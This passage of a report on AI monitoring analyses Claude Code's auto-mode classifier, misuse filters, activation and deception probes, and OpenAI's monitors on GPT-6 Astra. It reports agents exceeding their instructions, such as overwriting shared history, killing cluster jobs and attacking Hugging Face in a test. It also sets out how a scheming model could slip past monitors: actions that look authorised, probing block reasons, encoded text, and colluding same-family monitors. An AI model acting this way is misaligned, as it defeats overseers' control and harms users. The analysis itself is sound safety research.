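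- Tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read and search files, run without a check, as do specific commands that the user has chosen always to allow. Auto mode suspends any permission broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
- The agent may edit files inside the project folder without a check, because version control software keeps a record of each change and lets people review it.
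- The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and the launching of helper agents.

The classifier was originally Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a long set of instructions. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's documentation. Fixed instructions explain how to work out what a command would really do and what the user has authorised. An organisation can edit the rest, which lists the systems it trusts, more than twenty kinds of action to block, and some exceptions. The blocked actions include destroying data, sending it outside, disabling logs and skipping a required review.

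Like the constitution behind the misuse classifiers, these rules are written in ordinary language and list what is harmless as well as what is harmful, so that the classifier does not block too much. But Anthropic uses the constitution to create training data, while the auto mode classifier reads its rules each time it makes a decision. Customers can therefore change the rules to fit their own servers and policies without training anything.

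In the first stage, the classifier decides whether to block an action with a yes or no and no reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it would block the action, the same model rereads the same material in a second stage and reasons step by step before giving a final decision. Only the last instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

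Claude Code auto mode runs the same model over the same text twice, whereas the misuse cascade uses a different kind of detector at each stage. Auto mode's two stages are therefore more likely to make the same mistakes.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to step in. A wrong block therefore usually leads to just one retry, which is even less disruptive than a wrongly refused answer in a chat.

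### Why the classifier ignores the agent's own words

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's other text because it might contain a persuasive but false claim, such as that the user had already approved the action. Anthropic also removes the results of earlier commands because an attacker's planted text would appear there.

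The classifier can often do without this material. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send a project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to obey. The classifier never reads the file, but it can detect that the agent is sending passwords to an outside address without the user having asked for it. Anthropic accepts that leaving this material out loses some information. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a specific computing job that the user did not name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

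Anthropic compared this arrangement with two others. The classifier did worse on the overeager actions when it also received the agent's prose and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

Anthropic later gave the classifier more context. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier now also receives the project's standing instructions, and before a command that might wipe out unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and sends the classifier a report that the agent has no part in writing.

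The misuse classifiers improved when they read more of the conversation, while auto mode worked better when it read less. The misuse classifiers monitor users, and the model's answer helps show what a user was really asking for. Auto mode monitors the agent, so it judges the agent's actions against the user's messages, because the agent's own explanations come from the suspect.

This makes auto mode a poor defence against misuse. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, reports that auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the instruction came from the user. This is reasonable for an employee working on their own project, but the people who directed Claude Code in the espionage campaign were also its users, so their instructions would have counted as authorisation. Anthropic has since added a few prohibitions that a user's request cannot override, including one on sending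 code or secrets outside, but a user can still leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

When an agent hands work to a helper agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the helper does may look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the helper starts and reviews the helper's actions when it finishes. The agent also reads the results of tool calls, which the classifier doesn't see, so a separate probe scans them for prompt injections and warns the agent about any it finds.

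### Nine misses out of fifty-two

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal use of Claude Code, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 data-theft attempts generated for the test.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and careful check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

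Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the filter alone would block 850. The careful check reduces this to 40, clearing about 95% of the false flags, but it also releases about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data thefts that the filter had caught. The earlier worked example assumed that a second check would keep 90% of true flags and clear 99% of false ones, and the 99% figure was a little optimistic.

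Even a 0.4% false-positive rate adds up over a long session. If the classifier reviews 26 harmless actions, there is about a 10% chance that it wrongly blocks at least one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites a finding from Gusto, a payroll company, that about 10% of its sessions included a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But false positives alone could produce a similar rate in sessions of that length, so Gusto's figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were useful.

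The 17% miss rate means the classifier missed about 9 of 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic would need around 220 cases to know the rate to within five percentage points. These are hard to collect, because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice.

The confidence interval also doesn't account for two possible biases. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same 52 actions to tune the filter and to compare options for what the classifier should read, so the filter's 6.6% miss rate in particular may be lower than it would be on new cases.

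The interval for the data thefts is narrower, about 4% to 7%, because there are 1,000 of them. But these thefts are invented, and if real thefts differ from them, we can't learn much about the real ones from even a large number of invented cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might respond by overwriting the project's shared history. The classifier would classify this as dangerous but accept the vague request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

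Repeated attempts help the monitor in Greenblatt's plan, because a single catch leads to a ban. In auto mode, they make it more likely that a dangerous action gets through, because a block stops only one action and the agent carries on. If an agent attempts three separate dangerous actions and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each, the chance that at least one gets through is 43%.

### How well do people do the same job?

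A miss rate of 17% would compare poorly with a careful human reviewer's, and Anthropic said in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who really did check every command. In August it published a comparison with how people behave in practice. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported that human testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Anthropic's own post gives the same figures and the counts behind them.

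Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. At one point in each session, the firm replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
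|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers also caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, but they caught only 6. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to spot as well. Requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

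Fatigue explains part of the testers' poor result. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Even 17% is low, so most testers were not reading closely from the start. In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests.

These testers were doing a monitor's job, looking through a stream of mostly harmless commands with no hint that any one of them mattered. An auditor, by contrast, sees only a few cases, already marked as suspicious, and knows that harm is a real possibility. The study therefore supports putting people after the filter and giving them few cases, though it doesn't measure how well they would do in that role.

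People seem to engage more with plans than with single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole task, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, since a user may just want a different approach. Still, an auditor who sees a whole task can probably judge danger better than one who sees isolated commands. A company could test this by slipping known dangerous cases into its auditors' queue, much as the research firm did with its testers.

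The comparison probably makes people look somewhat worse than they are. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also reports only how many dangerous commands each side caught, not how many harmless ones each would have blocked, and a reviewer who refused everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

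Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. He pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

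A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so for many users the realistic alternative to auto mode is no review. Anthropic's documentation now describes auto mode as the default mode on every plan, though the company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### "Regardless of which threat produced the action"

Anthropic says that although it tuned the classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, the defence applies "regardless of which threat produced the action". If this is right, work on preventing ordinary accidents also protects against a scheming model, and a company can act without knowing which kind of problem it has.

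The classifier can block an action without anyone first establishing the agent's motive. At Anthropic, for example, auto mode stopped an agent that tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of processors. The classifier doesn't see the agent's prose, which should also help against a scheming model, since lies about a command's purpose never reach the classifier. Anthropic adds that the classifier complements a monitor that reads the chain of thought. The classifier can catch a model that hides its reasoning, while the monitor may catch one whose actions look harmless.

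The chance of a block depends on the action's cause, however. The classifier missed 17% of the overeager actions but only 5.7% of the staged data thefts. Unlike data theft, an overeager action is close to something the user asked for, and most of the misses happened because the classifier misjudged whether the user had consented. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later got some simulated attacks past the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The miss rate for a scheming model could be much higher than any of these, because the model would have a reason to choose actions that look as if the user wanted them.

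The results for prompt injection are much stronger, but largely because the models themselves resist the attacks. In tests by Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The firm also tested Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, and only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, so the classifier had almost no attacks left to block. Developers couldn't rely on the model's own resistance in this way if the model were scheming.

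None of the test sets contains behavior from a real scheming model, and Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise. Anthropic was able to test its misuse classifiers by paying people to attack them, because a red-teamer who wants a bounty behaves much like a malicious user. The closest equivalent for auto mode is a staged attack, in which someone else decides what a misaligned agent would try.

Auto mode's response to a blocked action also suits a well-meaning agent better than a hostile one. It gives the agent a reason for each block and lets it try again, usually with no person involved, whereas Greenblatt wanted to hide detection from attackers. An overeager agent can use the reason to find a safer route, but a scheming model could use it to learn where the limits are.

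Finally, auto mode lets the agent edit files in the project folder without the classifier checking the edits. This is sensible for accidents, because people can see the changes and undo them. But Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that does its damage by writing a security hole into the code it was asked to work on. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode blocks an agent from merging a change that no human has approved, so the human reviewer would have to find the hole.

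## Which model does the watching: weaker monitors and detectors trained for another purpose

Auto mode has one Claude model check the work of another. This is reasonable if the agent is merely overeager, because the monitor has no reason to hide what the agent does. If the agent might be scheming, the company also has to ask whether a closely related monitor would report what it found. Developers often choose a monitor weaker than the model it watches, both against malicious users and against possible schemers. Their reasons differ in the two cases, so a stronger monitor can help with one problem and make the other worse.

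### Cheap monitors and trustworthy monitors

Companies use weaker monitors against malicious users mainly because they cost less. A commenter on *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 post about misuse filters, pointed out that using a model to monitor itself roughly doubles a company's computing costs. The commenter argued that companies know a more expensive monitor would work better but don't think it is worth that much. A reply suggested using a smaller model from the same family, which might add only about 10%, though nobody had tested this.

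Suppose a company is willing to spend that extra 10%. A monitor as expensive as the model could then read only one conversation in ten. Even if it caught 95% of the harmful conversations it read, it would catch only 9.5% of all harmful conversations. A monitor that costs a tenth as much could read every conversation, so it would do better as long as it caught more than 9.5% of the harmful ones.

The main reason to use a weaker model to monitor a possible schemer is trust. If computing power were free, a company would presumably use its most capable model to monitor for misuse, but it might still want a weaker one to watch for scheming, because the most capable model is the one suspected of it. Close relatives of that model are not obviously safer, since the company probably trained them on similar data with similar methods.

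A related monitor could fail in two ways. It might share the suspect's aims and knowingly give sabotage a low score. Or it might be honest but share the suspect's blind spots. For example, if both models learned that an insecure way of storing passwords is normal, the monitor would approve it. Shared blind spots also matter for misuse, because a jailbreak that fools one copy of a model may fool another. Developers can look for blind spots by testing the monitor on known cases. Shared aims are harder to find, because a scheming monitor could do well on the tests and fail only when it mattered. A monitor from another developer might be less likely to share the suspect's aims, but the company would have to show its confidential work to a competitor or settle for an openly released model.

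There is little direct evidence on how monitoring is affected when the monitor and the model it checks come from the same family. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) found some by accident while comparing 33 monitors for *BELLS-O*. They had used an uncensored Mistral model to write some of their harmful test requests, and a small Mistral monitor caught about 97% of the harmful requests, well ahead of the other monitors. They suspected that it was picking up statistical traces of text written by a related model. When they had an unrelated model reword the 380 machine-written requests, the Mistral monitor's score fell to 94%, while the other monitors' scores barely changed.

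This monitor was more likely to flag a text if a model from its own family wrote it, so the result is not evidence that monitors are less likely to flag related models. But it suggests that whether a monitor flags a text can depend on which model wrote it as well as on what the text asks for. A company that tests its monitor on attacks written by models from the monitor's own family might therefore overestimate how well it detects attacks.

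### Specialised filters against general models

In AI research, the "bitter lesson" is that general methods with a lot of computing power tend to beat specialised ones. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested whether this applies to misuse monitors. They collected 990 direct requests covering 11 kinds of harm, with equal numbers of harmless, borderline and harmful requests. They then used jailbreak techniques to make more than 5,000 disguised versions. They gave these requests to five specialised filters on the market and to six general models told only to classify each request as harmful or benign.

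Mariaccia and colleagues combined the results into one score:

score = ¼ × direct harmful requests caught + ¼ × harmful jailbreaks caught + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate)

| Monitor | Type | Direct requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
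| Mistral Large | General | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The two detection columns in the paper's ranking appear to have their headings swapped, since its breakdown by type of harm shows that LLM Guard detected almost no direct requests.

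All six general models scored higher than all five filters, though the gap between Mistral Large and NeMo was well within the margin of error. NeMo was the only filter built on a general model, GPT-3.5 with a long prompt. LLM Guard caught most jailbreaks but almost never flagged a plainly worded request for something dangerous. It and similar filters had apparently learned to recognize jailbreaks rather than harmful requests. According to the accompanying post, some filters flagged anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

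The scoring method favors such filters. A filter that never flagged anything would get 0.5, and the false-positive rate covers only direct requests, so flagging the hot chocolate recipe doesn't lower any filter's score. On the other hand, the developers of LLM Guard and Prompt Guard designed them to detect attacks, not harmful topics. Mariaccia and colleagues replied that a filter in real use has to detect both. They could not test the private monitors that large AI companies run, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

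The harmless requests may also have been too easy to recognize as harmless. A commenter on the post said that general models often find far-fetched ways an innocent question could cause harm, and that customers would notice even a 1% error rate. The results depended on what each developer considers harmful. The general models caught nearly all requests about weapons of mass destruction but at most 30% of "expert advice" requests, of which Lakera Guard caught 43%. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily close that gap, because its developer may not want it to flag such requests.

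General models also often answered requests that they judged harmful when asked separately to classify them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers and classifications disagreed about 30% of the time, and Mistral Large's more than half the time. These figures seem to include cases where the model refused a request it considered harmless. A company can use this gap against malicious users by having a second copy of the model judge each request before the first copy answers it. Mariaccia and colleagues also had three different models vote, which raised detection from 90% for the best single model to 94%, though they tested this on only 100 requests.

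The 2026 comparison by Waibl and colleagues makes the bitter lesson less clear. The best specialised filter, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of direct harmful requests with no false alarms. The best general model caught 93.5%, which was not significantly different. The specialised filters were typically about five times faster, so a company had little reason to use a general model for this job.

General models still did better on jailbreaks. When harmless requests were put in a jailbreak's wording, the median specialised detector flagged about 50% of them, compared with about 14% for the median general model. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of harmful requests worded this way but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. However, one way of disguising text got past 17 of the 19 monitors, including both types, more than half the time.

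Newer and larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of harmless requests, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, but caught only slightly more of the harmful ones (77.7%, up from 76.6%). GPT-5.4 also raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2, but it caught 86.4% of attacks, down from 90.5%. Fewer false alarms give auditors time to review cases that score lower. Still, a company that buys a stronger monitor shouldn't assume the monitor will miss fewer attacks at the same setting.

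None of these results cover misaligned models. The benchmark includes three of the four systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI but leaves out loss of control, which Waibl and colleagues considered "not applicable" to systems of this kind.

### When the monitor understands less

A monitor has to answer quickly, so it is often less capable than the model it protects. Wybitul (2025) notes in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that attackers can exploit this difference. For example, LLM Guard caught none of the harmful requests that Mariaccia and colleagues had encoded in simple ways. If the main model can decode such a request and the monitor can't, the user can communicate with the main model undetected.

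A misuse monitor that misses a harmful request may still catch the misuse when it reads the model's answer. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs instructions simple enough to follow, and a fairly weak monitor should be able to understand them too. The user might ask for an encoded answer, but a company can block any text that its monitor can't read, though this will cause some false alarms.

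Weak trusted monitors are most useful when a company can list the dangerous actions in advance, and least useful when the harm is hidden in expert work. Suppose a scheming agent writes two thousand lines of encryption code with one subtle flaw that it could use later. A weaker monitor might see ordinary code and approve it. The same monitor could easily notice the agent sending a password file to an outside address, because it can recognize that action as suspicious without following the agent's reasoning.

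This gap may also grow with each new model. When a company releases a more capable model, it can upgrade its misuse monitor too, if it is willing to pay. But if it trusts its scheming monitor only because that monitor is too weak to scheme, upgrading would remove its reason for trust. To keep the gap from growing, the company would need other evidence that a stronger monitor was honest.

### Reading the model's internal state

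Activation probes avoid part of this dilemma. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at every layer represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe takes these activations as input, so it benefits from the model's understanding of the text so far, but it is too simple to have aims of its own.

The simplest kind of probe has one weight for each number in the list. If **x**ⱼ is the list for token *j*, **w** is the list of weights and *n* is the number of tokens, then

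score = (1/*n*) × (**w**·**x**₁ + **w**·**x**₂ + … + **w**·**x**ₙ)

For each token, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results to get a score, then it averages the scores. To train it, developers run labelled examples through the model and adjust the probe's weights until harmful examples score higher than harmless ones.

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens fails when the harm is a small part of a long text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind tested probes for cyber misuse on prompts that consisted mostly of several hundred thousand tokens of harmless code. A harmful request of 20 tokens has almost no effect on an average over 900,000. Probes that took the highest score instead of the average detected the request, but one of them also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, because a long text nearly always contains something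 that looks suspicious on its own. The design that DeepMind selected for further tests averages the scores within each run of ten tokens, then takes the highest of those averages.

| Harmful prompts missed | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
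| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests another model had disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model and did about as well overall. DeepMind had trained it only on short prompts and conversations, but a better design let it handle long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. However, the probe still missed more than 40% of the disguised requests and a quarter of the conversations that turned malicious, even though its training had included similar conversations. A probe can use the main model's interpretation of a request, but it has to recognise the pattern that this interpretation produces in the activations, and an unfamiliar attack may produce a different pattern.

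McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise any conversation in which the model's response could have serious consequences, such as a medical question or a complaint about a dangerous building site. These probes suit a company that worries about both users and models, because what they detect doesn't depend on who is at fault. But they flag honest patients as well as attackers, so they are better for choosing which conversations to examine than for deciding whom to block.

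The probes were trained on invented conversations and tested on other datasets, many of which contained real ones. Performance was measured with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The best probe averaged more than 0.95 on the development datasets. But in the final tests, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. AUROC can be high despite such results because it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would flag far too many conversations for a company to use.

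Adding just 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed the best language model that relied on a prompt alone. A company may have no such examples of scheming, so it would have to hope that a detector trained on something else also works for scheming.

### From cyber misuse to misbehaving agents

Martin and Roger (May 2026) tested this directly in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*. They trained openly available Qwen3 models to answer a single yes-or-no question about a text, then gave them a different question about a different kind of text. One training set had 50,000 invented conversations, and the model had to decide whether the user in each one wanted help with a cyberattack. Another was about chemical weapons, and a third, included as a comparison unrelated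 to harm, asked whether film reviews were positive.

The main test used records of AI agents doing coding tasks. Some of the agents also carried out a side task that nobody had requested, such as weakening a security policy. Training on other agent records improved the models' performance on this test, and training only on cyber misuse gave 75% as much improvement. The other training sets helped less.

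Misuse data also helped when some agent data was available. Martin and Roger added cyber conversations to a small set of agent records, and performance was still improving when the conversations outnumbered the records by 14 to 1. This is probably the study's most useful result for a company with plenty of labelled misuse but little labelled misbehaviour by agents. Monitors that had practised ignoring attackers' instructions to them in users' messages also got better at ignoring such instructions in agents' records.

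The training had some effects beyond yes-or-no answers. One model trained only on cyber misuse also became better at classification when it could reason first, with its AUROC rising from 0.84 to 0.94. Martin and Roger also asked a model trained on cyber misuse to summarise agent records. It mentioned the side tasks about as often as before training, but was more likely to describe them as suspicious. An untrained model might call the same action a helpful security update, and an auditor who read only that summary could dismiss the case.

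Training on one task also caused two kinds of failure. In the first, which Martin and Roger call "overflowing", a model trained to flag cyberattacks also flagged chemical weapons and misinformation, even though the prompt asked only about cyberattacks. This might be harmless in a general misuse filter but would be confusing in a system that sends each type of case to a different team.

The second failure, "sticking", is more worrying for a monitor with two jobs. After training on cyber misuse, a model was asked whether the user in similar conversations was French. It kept saying yes to the harmful conversations, although it had answered correctly before the training. If a company reused its cyber monitor to look for misaligned agents, the monitor might flag an agent doing legitimate security work because the subject was dangerous, instead of checking whether the agent had done something its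 user didn't want.

Martin and Roger largely fixed both failures by training the models afterwards on a wide range of ordinary instructions, which slightly reduced their accuracy on the original task. Mixing the two kinds of training was less effective. Each classification example trained the model on only one token, while an ordinary answer had about 4,000, so the classification examples had little influence.

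This is a rare test of one detector on both users and agents, but the side tasks were staged and involved no real scheming. The results therefore show only that a misuse detector can learn to flag actions nobody asked for. The 75% figure is a share of an improvement in AUROC, so it doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the detector would catch at a false-positive rate low enough for real use. The experiments also used a small set of tasks and mostly one family of models.

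### Detecting deception without agreed examples

A company could try to detect deception itself instead of looking for dangerous actions. *Rift* (2026) describes probes trained to separate lies from honest answers in a small Qwen model. Each probe was trained on one subject (geography, science or history) and had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. But there were only 12 facts per subject, and all the lies followed the same template. The paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the template instead of deception.

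*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) examined this problem in Google's Gemma 3 models. Deception probes scored above 0.96 on standard tests but became unreliable when the conditions changed. After training on deceptive text in a variety of styles, they averaged about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. This suggests that the earlier failures came from narrow training data rather than an inherent limit of probes. The result doesn't show that the probes would recognise a different kind of deception, only a familiar kind in a new style.

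To find that out, researchers would need examples of the deception they are worried about. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody has enough. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They contrast this with simpler deception in animals, such as a stick insect that looks like a twig whether or not anything is watching, or an opossum that plays dead by instinct. A poker player's bluff is strategic because it depends on what the opponent will think, and the player would play differently against a different opponent.

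It is often unclear which of these a model resembles. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, but penalised it if its summaries mentioned nationality. The model learned to avoid the penalty by describing the other applicants more critically. It might have planned to hide its reasons, or training might have given it a habit of writing harshly about certain people. If researchers wrongly label this as strategic deception, they will mark a detector as mistaken when it correctly doesn't flag it.

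Researchers often create examples of lying by putting a model in a fictional situation that encourages it. Smith and colleagues doubt that these examples count as lying, because the model may just be playing the character it was given. A prompt can also change what the model seems to believe, so a statement that contradicts what the model said elsewhere may be honest in its new context.

They see some value in the available workarounds. A model's chain of thought can reveal an intention to deceive, and they consider labels based on that reasoning sound for current models, though perhaps not for future ones. Models are also easier to study than human suspects in one respect, because researchers can rerun a model with one detail changed, such as what the other party knows, to see whether the deception depends on it.

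Misuse researchers have far better examples. Besides paying red-teamers, they can collect jailbreaks that people really use and ask security experts to label requests. A request for working ransomware is harmful whatever the user is thinking.

Some misuse labels are disputed too. In Wybitul's example, either a vaccine researcher or a terrorist could ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A company can't tell which from the text alone, so Wybitul proposes checking the user's credentials. Waibl and colleagues left borderline requests out of their benchmark, which makes its labels more reliable but probably makes its scores higher than a company would see in practice. Still, a company can often learn more about a user from outside the conversation, but it has no equivalent record of what a model intended.

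Developers can avoid part of the problem by labelling an agent's actions according to their effects. A tester can check whether an agent disabled a log or copied a password without knowing why, then measure how often the monitor catches such actions. An auditor who reviews a flag from real use still has to consider why the agent acted.

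## Two monitors on one model: OpenAI's checks on GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it put two monitors on the model. One looks for users who want to do harm, and the other looks for signs that Astra has gone beyond what its user asked for. Either can stop a task, but the person who decides whether the flag was correct is different for each monitor.

### Two routes to the same damage

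Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, describes two ways this ability could lead to severe harm. A malicious person could use Astra to attack such systems, or Astra could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

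OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives examples of both misuse and harmful actions by the model itself. A malicious user might build a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disrupt industrial control systems, or break into the international financial system and cause billions of dollars in losses. Even without a malicious user, Astra might gain access it was never given, evade security controls, or act against an outsider's live systems.

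The second pathway also exists during development, before a model has customers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July, although OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack. The company therefore also runs a misalignment monitor internally, and it based the customer monitor on this internal one.

### Checking the user

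OpenAI's misuse monitor covers cybersecurity and dangerous work in biology and chemistry. Like Anthropic's cascade, it starts by running a fast classifier on every message, in this case to pick out those on these subjects. A language model trained to apply OpenAI's policy then classifies the threat the answer poses, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation probes. If the probes find signs in Astra's internal state that it is about to write something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check determines whether to continue.

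An innocent user may notice only a delay. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about an extra check does not by itself mean that the user has broken a rule. OpenAI also delays answers as a mild first measure against individual users who may be violating its policies. It withholds the whole answer while it runs more checks, and the user receives nothing if the answer fails them.

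Repeated flags can lead to action against the account. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for API customers, a customer whose suspicious activity passes certain thresholds may temporarily lose access to the model while OpenAI reviews it. Many of these customers run apps with their own users, so OpenAI asks them to attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for one user, to each request. OpenAI can then cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings, where it might otherwise cut off the whole organisation.

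Identifiers also make the flags more informative. Suppose an app has 5,000 users who each send 200 requests a week, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in 2,000. The app would get about 500 false flags a week, so 20 true flags from one attacker would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. A typical innocent user would average only 0.1 false flags a week. If false flags fell at random, the chance of such a user getting five in a week would be less than one in ten million. In practice, false flags cluster on people such as security researchers, so someone still has to review the case.

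A safety identifier is much weaker than the passport check in Greenblatt's plan. The customer assigns it, and OpenAI recommends using a scrambled email address or username so that OpenAI receives no personal information. OpenAI also relies on the customer to stop a blocked user from opening another account. Customers have a reason to do this because the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

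The length of a restriction and the chance of reversing it depend on the type of check. For cybersecurity, customers who think OpenAI has restricted them by mistake can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI's older process, which it introduced with GPT-5 and describes mainly in terms of biology and chemistry, starts with errors and a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue beyond a set time, usually seven days, the organisation loses access. OpenAI can also block a single identifier when it is highly confident of a violation, and says it cannot currently undo such a block. People who receive a warning about their own account can appeal through a link in the email.

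OpenAI can also take milder steps with accounts it considers higher-risk, by making Astra refuse a wider range of requests and letting the monitor read more context. It may also invite a user to apply to a programme for vetted security researchers, who get more help with work that looks like an attack. OpenAI concedes that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

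An attacker can learn something from all these warnings, which Greenblatt wanted to avoid. On its help page, OpenAI even advises users to narrow a blocked request and try again if the work is allowed. This advice helps honest researchers, and the account-level thresholds are partly meant to catch people who keep trying for other reasons.

### Checking the agent

The misalignment monitor reads the whole conversation, including Astra's chain of thought and actions. It looks for signs that Astra has misread or exceeded its instructions in ways that could have serious consequences, such as opening or transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for API customers, a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions. It does not establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed.

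The review is asynchronous, so Astra keeps working while the monitor reads. If an agent deletes a folder, the files may be gone before the monitor reaches that step, and stopping the conversation will not bring them back. The monitor therefore mainly limits how much further a bad task can go.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a feature called auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands before they run outside a restricted area. Claude Code's auto mode works in much the same way. OpenAI also tells customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

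When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user can often read an explanation and compare it with what they wanted. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises users to leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether continuing is appropriate. If they think the agent acted safely and followed their instructions, they can resume the task, and the monitor stays active. On mobile devices, and for customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, there may be no detailed explanation and no way to resume.

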